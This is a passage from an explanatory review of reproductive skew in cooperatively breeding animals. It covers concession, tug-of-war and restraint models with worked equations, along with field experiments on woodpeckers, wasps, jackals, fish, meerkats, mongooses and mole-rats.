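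Red-cockaded woodpeckers are short of a different resource: the holes they dig in living pines for roosting and nesting. Digging one takes at least ten months and usually several years; according to *The Dynamics of Cavity Excavation and Use by the Red-Cockaded Woodpecker*, it can take more than 13 years in longleaf pine. A typical group is a breeding pair with one to three male helpers, and each bird has its own hole.

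Walters and colleagues tested whether birds stayed at home to compete for territories that already had holes. In the Sandhills of North Carolina, they chose 20 sites with suitable forest but no holes, and 20 abandoned sites where most holes were no longer usable. They paired similar sites and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would get two finished holes and three partly drilled ones. They cleared undergrowth at the control sites too, so that clearing alone could not explain a difference.

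By July 1989, woodpeckers had occupied 18 of the 20 drilled sites and none of the 20 controls. After allowing for birds that had only moved between sites, the population had gained 12 social units, seven of them pairs and five single males. The birds had settled nine of the ten drilled sites that had never had holes before, whereas before the experiment they had settled 0.75 new territories a year across the whole study area.

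Only five of the 12 males in these new units had been helpers. Another five were probably young or wandering birds looking for a place, and two had bred elsewhere. The experiment clearly shows that the supply of holes limits the number of groups. The evidence that a shortage of holes keeps helpers at home is good but rests on fewer birds. The experiment can't test the claim about sharing, because the researchers did not compare how groups shared breeding before and after drilling.

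The empty sites were already habitable. Woodpeckers sometimes sleep in the open for months after losing a hole, so they could have done the same at the empty sites while digging new holes. Walters and colleagues call the limitation "self-imposed". The birds stayed because starting from nothing was worth less to them than waiting for a territory with holes.

### Are the prospects bad, or is home good?

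In 1987 Peter Stacey and David Ligon proposed that young animals stay because staying brings benefits of its own. Biologists call these the benefits of philopatry, which means remaining where one was born. *Age- and sex-dependent variation in relatedness corresponds to reproductive skew, territory inheritance* (Josi, Heg and colleagues, 2021) lists several for cooperative breeders, including a lower risk of death, a share of the breeding and a chance to inherit.

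The two accounts overlap a great deal, because an animal should stay whenever staying is worth more than leaving, whether home is unusually good or the alternatives are unusually bad. Härdling (2003) repeats a common description of them as "two sides of the same coin". The warblers fit both, since they left when good land was free and stayed when only poor land was available. The splendid fairy-wrens are harder to explain by constraints alone. Males that helped for more years also persisted longer in the population. This may mean that home was safer, but a male also has to stay alive to help for many years.

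A safe territory does not necessarily make a group more equal. In the concession model, an unrelated subordinate with *x* at 0.3 and *k* at 2 needs 15% of the young to stay. If living on the territory also gives it safety worth 0.1 on the same scale, it needs only 0.2 young, or 10%. A dominant in full control can therefore capture the benefit of that safety by conceding less.

Both accounts assume that the subordinate is better off staying. Nonacs (2019), in *Reproductive skew in cooperative breeding*, cites a growing number of studies in which helpers seem to do worse than animals that breed alone. Nonacs simulated populations of 480 individuals, with one, two or five individuals for every breeding site. The results suggest that cooperative breeding first evolves when breeding sites are scarce, animals can choose among them, and parents manipulate their offspring into helping. A parent that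 makes its offspring a poor competitor may keep a helper that would otherwise have done better to leave. The offspring's poor prospects outside the group are then partly the parent's doing, and measuring the free land nearby would not reveal them.

### Does a better outside option make a group more equal?

Evidence on sharing is much scarcer. The paper-wasp experiment comes closest to providing it, because it changed the options that subordinates had outside their groups and studied those that stayed. Grinsted and Field assigned nine subpopulations in southern Spain to three treatments and measured foraging on 43 nests that they left intact. They left three subpopulations unchanged. In another three, they removed 50–75% of the other nests with all their residents, which freed nesting spots. In the last three, they removed up to 75% of the nests but released one wasp from each, which provided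 both free spots and potential nesting partners.

Subordinates foraged significantly less than in the controls only when both free nesting spots and partners were available. Free spots alone had a small effect that could have been due to chance. This makes sense for a wasp that rarely succeeds alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the nests of 66 females, and only two are known to have started nesting by themselves, while at least 41 joined others. Foraging is dangerous, so subordinates benefit from doing less of it, but the researchers did not measure how much each wasp bred.

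Golden jackals offer a test that includes breeding. *Reproductive options in cooperatively breeding golden jackals (Canis aureus)* (Moehlman and Hofer, 2025) reports on families followed on the Serengeti plains of Tanzania from 1977 to 1990. A pair holds a territory, and some of its yearlings stay for a season to feed and guard the next litter. From 1985 the jackals were probably exposed to parvovirus, which kills pups. With fewer young jackals competing for each vacancy, the estimated number of breeding places per candidate rose from 0.130 to 0.421. The researchers assumed that a newcomer would breed as well as an established pair without helpers, so these numbers are also their estimates of *x*.

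An unaided pair raised 1.17 pups on average, and a helper added about 0.58, which makes *k* about 1.49. With *r* at 0.5, the concession formula says that a subordinate should stay without breeding if *x* is below 0.247. Before the virus, *x* was below that threshold, but afterwards it was 0.421, for which the formula gives a staying incentive of about 23% of the pups. Yet some yearlings kept helping, and the researchers did not see any breed alongside their parents. They conclude that the parents were winning a conflict over breeding, because the parents had more to gain from a helper than the helper had to lose.

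A simpler explanation is that the 0.247 threshold doesn't apply to a yearling living with both its parents, because it gains as much from a new sibling as from a pup of its own. Such a yearling should stay without breeding as long as *x* is below *k* − 1, which is 0.49. Moehlman and Hofer's estimates are consistent with this: after the virus arrived, helping was worth 0.290 to a yearling and leaving was worth 0.246. The parents therefore didn't need to concede anything, even though the value of leaving had tripled.

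The jackal data give some support to the claim about staying but none to the claim about sharing. Ten of the 24 litters before the virus had helpers, compared with two of the 12 afterwards. This drop is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small, and the virus also killed pups that might have become helpers.

More resources could also affect inequality without changing anyone's chance of leaving. *Resource availability and adjustment of social behaviour influence patterns of inequality* (Rodrigues, 2018) models groups of one strong and one weak breeder on rich or poor patches of land. The adults never leave, and a fixed fraction of their young disperse. Selection acts on how much each breeder helps or harms the other. If rich patches stay rich over generations, groups on them become more equal and more productive, and the gap between rich and poor groups widens. If patches keep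 switching between rich and poor, groups on rich patches tend to become more unequal, and the gap narrows. Field studies have found both patterns. Comparing groups on rich and poor land could therefore be misleading without accounting for how long the differences last.

The warblers on Cousin also show that constraints and skew can be only loosely connected. The island is equally full for both sexes, yet in a typical breeding attempt about 44% of subordinate females lay eggs in the dominant pair's nest, while only 15% of subordinate males father young in their group. Staying incentives don't easily explain the difference, because subordinate males are more likely than females to live with non-relatives. Under the concession model, they should therefore receive a larger share of reproduction, other things being equal. A dominant female may not be able to easily stop another female from adding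 an egg to a shared nest. If so, subordinate females breed because the dominant lacks control, and their prospects elsewhere matter little.

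## What changes when subordinates can resist?

Subordinate female Seychelles warblers may lay eggs because dominants can't easily stop them, rather than because dominants let them breed to keep them in the group. In 1998 Clutton-Brock raised this possibility as a general objection to the concession model. The two explanations often predict the same pattern.

In dwarf mongooses, older subordinate females breed more often than younger ones. They also have better prospects elsewhere, so a dominant would need to concede more to keep them. But they may instead breed more because they are harder to suppress. Or older females that fail to breed may tend to leave, which would raise the proportion of breeders among those that remain.

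Clutton-Brock (1998) argued that subordinate breeding often reflects a struggle between dominants and subordinates, and that the outcome depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. In *A model for the evolution of reproductive skew without reproductive suppression*, Cant (1998) examined the case where dominants don't control subordinates' breeding, so that breeding by subordinates adds to the total number of young.

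A subordinate's share depends on its prospects elsewhere if the dominant gives it that share to keep it from leaving, and on how well it competes if it has to win the share in a struggle.

### The tug-of-war model

Prompted by Magrath's criticisms of skew theory, Reeve and colleagues modeled the struggle mathematically. In their model, each animal can divert some of the group's resources from raising young to enlarging its own share, for example by fighting, guarding a nest or harassing a rival. The dominant diverts a fraction *d* of the resources and the subordinate a fraction *s*, which leaves the pair with an output of *k*(1 − *d* − *s*).

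The dominant's share of that output is *d*/(*d* + *bs*), and the subordinate's is *bs*/(*d* + *bs*), where *b* is the subordinate's competitive efficiency. If the two are strangers, their numbers of young are

Dominant: *k*(1 − *d* − *s*) × *d*/(*d* + *bs*)

Subordinate: *k*(1 − *d* − *s*) × *bs*/(*d* + *bs*)

More effort gives an animal a larger share of a smaller total. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can have more young by changing its effort alone. Setting the derivative of each expression to zero gives two conditions:

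*d*(*d* + *bs*) = *bs*(1 − *d* − *s*)

*s*(*d* + *bs*) = *d*(1 − *d* − *s*)

Dividing the first by the second gives *d*/*s* = *bs*/*d*, so *d* = *s*√*b*. Substituting this into the second condition and simplifying gives

*d* + *s* = 1 − *d* − *s*

so *d* + *s* is exactly one half. The pair wastes half of its potential output, however strong or weak the subordinate is. The dominant's share is

*s*√*b* / (*s*√*b* + *bs*) = 1/(1 + √*b*)

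| Subordinate's efficiency *b* | Dominant's effort | Subordinate's effort | Dominant's share of the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 45% | 91% |

A subordinate with a *b* of 0.25 puts in twice as much effort as the dominant and gets a third of the young. At 0.01, it puts in ten times the dominant's effort and gets 9%.

The weaker animal tries harder because effort reduces the pair's total output, and the animal with the larger share bears more of that loss. A subordinate with 9% of the young loses little when the total shrinks, so it has less reason to hold back.

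Both animals would do better if they stopped competing and kept the same shares, but such a truce is not stable in this model because, once neither is competing, either could take everything with even a tiny effort. In 1997, Reeve and Keller proposed that each animal could concede some breeding to the other in return for less destructive competition. These concessions, which Reeve and colleagues call "bribes", would reduce the waste and bring the division of breeding closer to what the concession model predicts.

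### What no longer matters, and what now does

The outside option, *x*, does not appear in the solution. As long as the subordinate does better in the group than it would by leaving, a small improvement in its prospects elsewhere has no direct effect on its share. In the concession model, by contrast, an unrelated subordinate gains exactly as much as its outside option improves.

Group productivity, *k*, has no effect on the shares either, but it does affect how many young each animal has. With *b* at 0.25, the subordinate gets a third of the half that remains, or *k*/6. If *k* doubles from 4 to 8, the subordinate's number of young doubles from 0.67 to 1.33. Under the concession model it would have *x* in both cases. A subordinate that can resist therefore benefits from making its group more productive, even when no other group wants its help.

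Relatedness has little effect on the dominant's share but greatly reduces waste. When *b* is 0.25, the dominant's share is 67% among strangers and 74% among full siblings, while the fraction of output lost falls from 50% to 21%, because each sibling also loses when the other's young go unraised. Reeve and colleagues calculate that raising relatedness from 0 to 1 never increases the dominant's share by more than 15 percentage points.

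In another version of the model, the two animals compete equally well but the subordinate controls less of the group's resources. This might apply to ant queens that store different amounts of food before founding a nest together. If the subordinate is a stranger with a tenth of the resources, it puts all of them into the contest and gets 32% of the young. With a quarter of the resources or more, it gets half. A full sibling with a tenth gets 45%, so relatives share more equally than strangers in this version, whereas the concession model predicts that they share less equally.

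A grown offspring living with both its parents is again an exception, because it should have no reason to compete with a dominant parent. A family can therefore have complete skew without suppression. The concession model predicts the same for a parent and one offspring, so high skew in such pairs can't show which model is right.

The two approaches also seemed to differ on aggression. In the tug-of-war model, relatives compete less. Supporters of the concession model expected more aggression among relatives, reasoning that higher skew makes the dominant's position more valuable, so a subordinate should test the dominant's strength more often.

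### Paying for peace

In Reeve and Ratnieks's 1993 model, the dominant controls breeding, but the subordinate can fight for control of the group. The model shows how large a peace incentive the dominant must concede to prevent a fight.

Suppose that the fight is to the death, that the winner then breeds alone with an output of 1, and that the subordinate wins with probability *f*. Peace is at least as good for the subordinate if

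*pk* + *r*(1 − *p*)*k* ≥ *f* + *r*(1 − *f*)

The smallest share that meets this condition is

*p* = [*f* − *r*(*k* − 1 + *f*)] / [*k*(1 − *r*)]

For strangers, the peace incentive is *f*/*k*, where *f* is the subordinate's chance of winning a fight. This has the same form as the staying incentive, *x*/*k*, and the dominant has to concede whichever is larger. If *k* is 2, *x* is 0.3 and the subordinate has a 40% chance of winning, the staying incentive is 15% and the peace incentive is 20%. If its chance is 20%, the peace incentive falls to 10%, and the staying incentive is enough to prevent a fight.

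Among relatives, the peace incentive exceeds a positive staying incentive only if *f* is greater than *x*/(1 − *r*). A relative has more to lose from a fight, because fighting could kill its kin and would end their joint production of young. In the earlier example, the younger sister stays without breeding, and she would gain from a fight to the death only if her chance of winning were above 75%. If the two were strangers and she received the staying incentive, any chance above 25% would be enough.

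Fights between group members are rarely fatal in vertebrates, so Cant and Johnstone (2000), in *Power Struggles, Dominance Testing, and Reproductive Skew*, also consider fights in which the loser has to leave and fights in which the loser becomes or remains the subordinate. The dominant's position is then much less secure. A subordinate that receives only a staying incentive is no better off than if it left, so if eviction is the worst that can happen, it may as well fight, even with a poor chance of winning.

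For an unrelated subordinate with an *x* of 0.3 and a 20% chance of winning, such a fight is worth

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

With *k* at 2, the dominant would have to concede 22% of the young to prevent a fight, although no peace incentive is necessary when fights are fatal. This calculation leaves out injury and lost time, which would make fighting less attractive. Nonacs and Hager point out that some models already include the chance of winning a fight in the value of the outside option. In those models, a separate peace incentive would count that advantage twice.

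Cant and Johnstone's analysis also weakens the prediction about aggression among relatives. In most of the cases they examine, relatedness makes a challenge less rewarding. The main exception is a highly productive group in which a fight reverses the two roles and even the loser receives a staying incentive. Skew can occur with more or less aggression, depending on whether it results from relatedness, productivity or scarce breeding places. A lack of aggression among relatives is therefore poor evidence against the concession model.

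### Holding back to avoid eviction

A subordinate that controls its own breeding may still depend on the dominant's tolerance. In Rufus Johnstone and Michael Cant's 1999 restraint model, the subordinate takes the largest share of the breeding it can without making eviction worthwhile for the dominant. That share is the upper limit of the window described earlier.

For a stranger, that limit is (*k* − 1)/*k*. The dominant gets 1, as it would alone, and the subordinate gets everything that its presence adds. If *k* rises from 2 to 4, the subordinate's output rises from 1 to 3. The restraint model thus reverses the concession model's predictions about usefulness and kinship:

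| Change | Subordinate's share: concession | Subordinate's share: restraint | Subordinate's share: tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outside option | Rises | Falls for relatives, no change for strangers | No direct effect |
| More useful subordinate | Falls | Rises | No effect |
| Closer relatedness | Falls | Rises | Changes little, or rises |

The concession column describes subordinates that receive a positive staying incentive.

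Fish provide the best evidence that subordinates hold back because of a threat. The coral-dwelling goby *Paragobiodon xanthosomus* lives in groups in which the largest fish breed and the others wait in order of size. Neighbours in the queue differ in size by a fairly regular amount. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010) reviews experiments in which Wong and colleagues broke this pattern by pairing fish of different sizes. Dominants tolerated much smaller partners but forcibly evicted those closer to their own size than any in natural groups. They had good reason to act early, because the largest subordinates often evicted them instead.

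In a second experiment, with intact groups in aquaria, subordinates stopped feeding as they approached the size at which eviction became likely. This suggests that they limit their own growth, and don't stay small only because larger fish take their food. Evictions are rare in nature, so an observer who had seen only natural groups could easily have concluded that the threat did not exist.

The clown anemonefish lives in a similar queue. In *Reproductive control via the threat of eviction in the clown anemonefish*, Rueger, Barbasch and colleagues (2018) tested whether maturing sexually puts a subordinate at risk of eviction, regardless of its size. Mature subordinates were seven times more likely to be evicted than immature ones of the same size. In a feeding experiment, the number of eggs rose by 205% in groups that received extra food and by 78% in the others. Rueger and colleagues conclude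 that limited resources create competition over breeding, which gives dominants a reason to object to another breeder. The eviction experiment shows that maturing raises the risk of eviction, but it doesn't directly show that subordinates stay immature for that reason.

Other fish may have to work for their place. When researchers removed helpers of the cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher* for four to six hours, the breeders attacked or evicted them on their return. Those that stayed then worked harder. In the laboratory, breeders evicted helpers when they had little need for help and let them back when they needed it. But when researchers kept helpers from defending the group against a predator, the breeders did not evict them. Cant suggests that this lapse in defense may have been too short to provoke eviction. In most other species, there is very little evidence that subordinates help in order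 to avoid eviction.

The threat of eviction seems to work in gobies because a subordinate loses a lot if evicted, while the dominant loses little. It works less well in banded mongooses, where eviction is often temporary. In *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010) found no sign that subordinate females hold back from breeding.

Subordinates can also refrain from breeding for reasons that involve no threat. Cant and Young (2013), in *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression*, mention youth, poor condition and a lack of unrelated mates. Benvenuto and Lorenzi, in *Social regulation of reproduction*, go further and propose treating skew as a decision by both sides, in which subordinates regulate their own breeding, instead of assuming that dominants control it.

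### When is a threat credible?

In 2000, Johnstone tried to combine the tug-of-war model, which omits leaving and eviction, with the concession and restraint models, which omit the struggle. In the combined model, each animal first gives the other the minimum share that makes the group worthwhile, and the two then compete for the rest. For strangers with *k* at 2 and *x* at 0.3, the subordinate would start with 15% and the dominant with 50%, and they would compete for the remaining 35%.

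In *How Threats Influence the Evolutionary Resolution of Within-Group Conflict*, Cant and Johnstone (2009) identify a flaw in this approach. The minimum shares are fractions of the full output, but competition uses up some of that output. If the contest uses up a tenth, the subordinate's 15% falls from 0.30 to 0.27, which no longer matches its outside option.

A 2006 model by Reeve and Shen avoids this error, but in it competition uses up the whole benefit of living together, so both animals end up with exactly what they would have had apart. Each also gives the other a free share while fighting hard over the rest. Cant and Johnstone prove that this can't be stable, because either animal would do better to concede less and fight less.

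Their own solution uses the outside option principle from the economics of bargaining. An outside option affects the division only if an animal would get more from it than from the contest inside the group. Otherwise the animal would be worse off taking the option, so its threat to do so is not credible.

There are four possible outcomes. The following examples are for strangers with an *x* of 0.3:

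| *k* | *b* | Young from the contest (dominant, subordinate) | Credible threat | Outcome (dominant, subordinate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.33, 0.67 | None | The contest decides (1.33, 0.67) |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.82, 0.18 | Subordinate leaves | Dominant competes less (1.80, 0.30) |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.83, 0.42 | Dominant evicts | Subordinate competes less (1.00, 0.41) |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 | Both | The group breaks up (1, 0.30) |

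In the first example, the subordinate's outside option could rise from 0.3 to 0.6 without affecting how many young it has. The dominant would have to take that option into account only if it rose above 0.67. In the second, the subordinate competes so badly that it relies on its ability to leave for protection, and the result resembles the concession model. The outside option sets the minimum a weak subordinate gets, and a stronger one can get more by competing.

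The third example shows that a threat can reduce waste. The subordinate loses almost nothing by competing less, and the pair's total output rises from 1.25 to 1.41. The threat is credible only because the pair produces too little for the dominant to reach 1 after the contest. At a *k* of 4, the same subordinate could compete at full strength without risking eviction, because evicting it would leave the dominant worse off. Nonacs and Hager give a similar example from wild turkeys. A male that displays to females with a subordinate partner might be able to evict that partner, but would then father fewer young.

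In the fourth example, a dominant with full control could concede 0.3 and keep 1.2, leaving itself better off than alone and the subordinate no worse off. Without that control, the two lose so much in the contest that neither gains by staying. A subordinate that can resist can therefore lose its place in a group that would otherwise have been worth forming.

Cant and Johnstone expect outside options to matter least among close relatives in productive groups, because these animals benefit from living together even after competing. They expect outside options to matter more in loose associations of non-relatives, where partners are easy to replace. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but prefer to bite their flesh, seem to fit this second case. In laboratory experiments where plates stood in for the larger fish, cleaners quickly learned to avoid their preferred food if eating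 it led experimenters to remove the plate.

A subordinate that challenges the dominant may also face attack from the rest of the group. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the dominant female smears a challenger with a chemical, and other workers seize and immobilise it. A challenger that could beat the dominant one-on-one may therefore still fail. Conversely, weaker individuals that could not beat a dominant alone may succeed by combining against it, as people sometimes do.

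### What each side knows

A threat works without a fight only if the other side knows roughly what would provoke it. A subordinate could find this limit by gradually claiming more, but this is dangerous if the punishment is severe. Cant and Young argue that breeding is especially hard to adjust in this way, because young come in whole numbers. If a dominant would tolerate a subordinate having a fifth of the young, but one offspring would be a third, the subordinate cannot have any young without risking punishment.

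Dominants have an incentive to exaggerate how readily they would attack, so subordinates should ignore signals that take no effort or risk. Charging or lunging at a subordinate is more convincing because it risks starting a real fight. Some routine aggression may therefore help prevent fights by making more serious threats believable.

Olivier and colleagues found that the subordinate, by contrast, should generally hide its outside options, but their model deliberately leaves out any ability to compete with the dominant or challenge it. In a model that included that ability, a strong subordinate might gain by revealing its strength while still hiding its outside options. Secrecy can also hurt the subordinate, as in a model by Akçay and others, cited by Olivier and colleagues, where limited information about each other's outside options can keep two animals from forming a group that would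 benefit both.

### How much depends on the form of the contest?

The tug-of-war's exact results depend on how effort turns into a share of the young. In the basic model, each animal's share depends on the ratio of their efforts. An animal that makes no effort gets nothing if the other makes any, so lasting peace is impossible. Cant and Young argue that this assumption fits some kinds of competition better than others. If two birds lay in the same nest and their chicks scramble for food, a female with no eggs there gets nothing. But if the birds compete by destroying each other's eggs, a female that destroys none may still have some surviving young.

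For the second kind of competition, they use a formula in which the difference between the two efforts determines the result:

Dominant's share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*D*(*bs* − *d*)))

Here *D* measures how decisive the contest is. It is high if a small advantage in effort wins nearly everything, and low if luck largely determines the result. If neither animal makes an effort, each gets half. For unrelated animals, a small effort by the dominant then increases its share at a rate of *D*/4, but reduces its output at a rate of one half, because it bears half of the lost production. Competing is therefore not worthwhile if *D* is below 2 for unrelated animals, or below 6 for full siblings.

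Two strangers with completely opposed interests can therefore live in peace and take equal shares, even if one is much stronger. In more decisive contests, the peace may be one-sided, with only the stronger animal making an effort and the weaker one submitting. The prediction that strangers waste half their output comes from the ratio formula and doesn't apply to every group in which subordinates can resist.

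Nonacs and Hager reach a similar conclusion by keeping the ratio but changing the returns to effort. In the basic model, each extra unit of effort adds equally to an animal's competitive strength. They use S-shaped curves instead, so a little effort achieves almost nothing, moderate effort achieves much more, and further effort adds little. The two animals compete in the same way in one example and use different methods in the other, as when a subordinate works less and the dominant responds with aggression.

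Many of the original predictions then fail. The dominant may put in more effort than the subordinate, or the subordinate may give up entirely. The dominant's share can rise or fall with relatedness. In one example, a subordinate that competes almost as well as the dominant gets the larger share. Under some conditions there is no stable solution, and the two go through cycles in which the subordinate competes harder, the dominant responds, the subordinate gives up and the dominant relaxes.

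This makes the tug-of-war hard to test in the field, because biologists rarely know the shape of these curves. Nonacs and Hager warn that with a suitable choice of functions, the models "could be made to fit all datasets". They also doubt the simple version, because it predicts that subordinates always compete harder than dominants and that unrelated pairs waste half of their potential. They consider these predictions obviously inconsistent with observations of cooperative groups.

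The limits on what each animal will accept are more robust because they don't depend on how the two animals compete. Nonacs and Hager therefore treat these limits as a test of the whole theory. If stable groups regularly divide breeding so that one member would do better by leaving, both the transactional models and the tug-of-war models are wrong about why the groups stay together.

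## How do dominant mammals suppress or expel rivals?

In Vehrencamp's 1983 model, the dominant loses nothing by dominating others, while in the simplest tug-of-war model, competing uses up half of what two unrelated animals could produce. In mammals, how much the dominant loses depends on the method. Dominant females attack rivals, drive them out of the group or kill their young, and in at least one species their smell seems to keep other females infertile. Meerkats, banded mongooses and naked mole-rats rely on these methods to different degrees.

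### Attack and eviction in meerkats

Meerkats are small southern African mongooses that live in groups of 3 to 50. Subordinates guard and feed the pups, most of which belong to a dominant pair. Subordinate females often become pregnant, but *Exceptional endocrine profiles characterise the meerkat* reports that dominant females produce more than 80% of the pups that survive to independence. Much of the difference arises after conception, because dominant females kill subordinates' pups or drive the mothers out of the group.

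Young, Carlson and colleagues (2006), in *Stress and the suppression of subordinate reproduction in cooperatively breeding meerkats*, linked eviction to infertility. According to Scientific American's *Reproductive Rule*, they found that a pregnant dominant chases and attacks the females most likely to compete with her, which are older, pregnant or distantly related to her, and keeps them out of the group for three weeks on average. The evicted females' stress hormones rise sharply, they conceive less often, and more of their pregnancies fail. Young and colleagues suggest that dominants may use stress as a backup when subordinates do not refrain from breeding.

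However, high stress hormones don't always indicate suppression. *Social conflict and costs of cooperation in meerkats* (Dantzer, Bennett and Clutton-Brock, 2017) found that subordinates also had higher levels when their group had young pups to care for. Stressing a subordinate may make her less useful. Nature Today's *Stressed-out meerkats less likely to help group* describes an experiment in which subordinate females helped less when stressed, although males helped more.

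### What rival pregnancies cost a dominant

Subordinates may breed more often under weak or ageing dominants, so a dominant's poor breeding record may have nothing to do with her rivals. To rule this out, Bell, Cant and colleagues prevented subordinate meerkats from breeding (*Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats*, 2014). In six wild groups they gave every subordinate female older than 180 days a contraceptive injection, and in six others they injected salt water. Each treatment lasted nine months, and the next year the groups swapped treatments. No female on contraceptives conceived, while 14 of the untreated subordinates did each year.

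Dominants attacked the infertile subordinates less, interrupted their foraging less and evicted fewer of them. This left more female helpers per pup, and these helpers brought the pups more food. The dominants also caught more food per minute and gained more weight during pregnancy. Their pups were heavier when they first left the burrow and grew faster afterward.

The pups were heavier even though fewer subordinates were producing milk. Subordinate meerkats that have given birth or lost a litter may suckle the dominant's pups, and Bell and colleagues found that each litter did better with more of these nurses. A subordinate's pregnancy can therefore benefit the dominant slightly, but the other effects outweighed this benefit.

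The contraceptive hormone might have changed the subordinates' behaviour directly. They were less submissive, but the researchers found no change in how much they moved about, watched for predators or groomed one another. The harm that rival pregnancies do is harder to separate from the burden of fighting them, because the injections removed both. The dominants' better foraging suggests that suppression itself is a burden. But the experiment did not compare dominants that suppress fertile rivals with dominants that tolerate them, so it can't show how much dominants gain overall from suppression.

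### Banded mongooses: eviction that doesn't deter

Banded mongooses are close relatives of meerkats, but most of their females breed. A group usually has one to five older, dominant females and a larger number of younger ones. The females come into season within days of each other, give birth in the same den and raise their pups as one litter. In the Ugandan population that Cant and colleagues followed from 1995 to 2008, an average of 71% of a group's adult females bred in each attempt.

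Some sharing of breeding may help everyone. A litter was more likely to survive its first month underground when more females contributed to it, and success per breeding female was highest when two to seven bred. But pups in very large litters survived less well after emerging. Genetic tests on 65 litters confirmed that the dominants' pups were less likely to reach three months of age when more females bred.

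Dominants respond with mass evictions. The researchers recorded 31, which removed an average of six females from groups with about nine. All took place when females were in season or pregnant. Pregnant subordinates were the most likely targets, but dominants often drove out others as well. All the evicted females eventually returned in 18 cases, some did in four, and none did in nine.

The earlier finding that subordinates don't hold back from breeding to avoid eviction rests on a comparison between groups of different sizes. Eviction becomes much more likely as the number of adult females grows, so if females held back to avoid it, they should breed less often in larger groups, but they did not. Temporary eviction also did not make females less likely to be pregnant at the next breeding attempt.

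Cant and colleagues offer two reasons why the threat of eviction might not stop females from becoming pregnant. One is that a female can wait to respond until she is actually evicted. Of 32 females that were evicted while pregnant and later returned, 25 lost their litters before returning. The loss may be a side effect of stress or an evolved way back into the group, but in either case a female that can return by losing a pregnancy has less reason to avoid one.

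The other reason is that evictions also hit females that aren't pregnant. A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose that a group has two subordinates, that breeding is worth 2 to each, and that eviction costs 3. The dominant evicts one subordinate if one breeds and both if both breed. The table shows what a subordinate can expect:

| Dominant's knowledge | Subordinate's choice | If the other holds back | If the other breeds |
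|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell who is breeding | Hold back | 0 | −1.5 |
| Can't tell who is breeding | Breed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Can tell who is breeding | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Can tell who is breeding | Breed | −1 | −1 |

If the dominant can't tell which of two subordinates bred, each has a 50% chance of being evicted. Each subordinate then does better by breeding, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither bred. If the dominant can identify breeders, holding back is always better. This may be why the threat of eviction works in gobies, where each fish only has to watch the one directly below it in the queue.

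A further reason may be that evicted mongooses seldom leave alone. *Demography and Social Evolution of Banded Mongooses* (Cant, Vitikainen and Nichols, 2013) reports that females never leave voluntarily, but that as many as 16 have left at once after an eviction. Such a band can take territory by force. Five of ten new groups that formed between 1997 and 2009 began when a band of females displaced the females of an existing group. A female evicted with five others may therefore have a much better outside option than one evicted alone.

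### A hidden threat to kill

Dominant mongooses also use a threat that observers rarely see them carry out. In *Policing of reproduction by hidden threats in a cooperative mammal*, Cant, Nichols and colleagues (2014) used contraceptive injections over seven years to change which females in a group had pups. Their results suggest that older females threaten to kill younger females' pups, but that a younger female can escape this threat by giving birth on the same day as the older females.

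Giving birth together protects younger females' pups because mothers apparently can't tell whose pups are whose. According to the University of Exeter, a female that kills pups in a mixed litter might kill her own. Older females can kill a younger female's pups without that risk if she gives birth at a different time or if they have no pups in the litter. The group's synchronized births may therefore result from conflict, even though they look cooperative.

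A threat can affect when females give birth without stopping them from breeding. The experiment therefore doesn't necessarily contradict *Live long and prosper*, which describes banded mongoose females as free of reproductive suppression because they breed from about the age of one until they die. In that study's population, females gave birth on the same day in 64% of breeding attempts, so synchronized birth is common but far from universal.

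### When does it pay to expel a helper?

An evicted subordinate can't feed the dominant's pups. A dominant female meerkat partly avoids this loss by evicting rivals during her own pregnancy and often taking them back afterwards. Suppose she would raise four pups if a subordinate helped without breeding, and three if the subordinate either bred or left for good. A temporary eviction that ends the subordinate's pregnancy is then worthwhile if the effort reduces the number of pups the dominant raises by less than one. This can fail because evicted females often die or start new groups with unrelated males.

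Permanent eviction makes more sense when a group already has plenty of helpers and each additional breeder increases competition among pups. Banded mongooses fit this pattern, since evictions occur mainly in groups with many females. After the nine evictions from which no female returned, the average number of adult females fell from 9.3 to 3.9, and fewer females bred in the next two breeding attempts.

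Dominants might evict subordinates to leave more food for themselves, or to prevent rivals from breeding or taking over. *Increased food availability raises eviction rate in a cooperative breeding mammal* reports that dominant female meerkats evicted more subordinates when researchers gave them extra food. If hunger were the main reason for eviction, they should have evicted fewer. A well-fed dominant may have more energy to fight, or may need her helpers less.

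Eviction can harm mongooses as well. EarthSky's *For female mongooses, being dominant has costs* reports that females that evict younger ones have lighter pups. University of Exeter's *Female mongooses help their pups by driving out rivals* describes later evidence that eviction improves those pups' chances of survival. Both findings can be true if the pups gain more from having fewer competitors than they lose by being born lighter. Eviction fights often injure mongooses and sometimes kill them, and the evicted females breed less successfully afterwards.

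### Why do mongooses share when meerkats mostly don't?

Bell and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two species care for their pups. Meerkat helpers feed any pup in the group, so a subordinate's litter takes food from the dominant's. In banded mongooses, each pup has a single adult escort that doesn't feed the others. Another female's pups therefore do less harm to the dominant's, and the dominant has less to gain by preventing their birth.

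Subordinate breeding still does dominants some harm, since their pups survive less well in large litters. The low skew in this species probably also reflects dominants' lack of precise control. They don't interfere when subordinates mate, and they can't safely kill pups in a mixed litter. Eviction is their main remaining option, but it harms them too and is poorly targeted. Subordinates would probably breed less if dominants could recognise their own pups, so low skew doesn't mean that dominants are generous. With only two species to compare, we can't tell how much of the difference each factor explains.

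### Naked mole-rats: infertility in a closed colony

Naked mole-rats live underground in dry parts of East Africa, usually in colonies of 60 to 70. One female, the queen, bears all the young and mates with one to three males. Leaving is difficult because the soil is soft enough for long-distance digging only briefly after rain, but some animals do leave. Bennett, Faulkes and Voigt (2022), in *Socially Induced Infertility in Naked and Damaraland Mole-Rats*, report that animals with a body type suited to leaving do little work, store fat and are hormonally ready to breed, but breed only after they leave.

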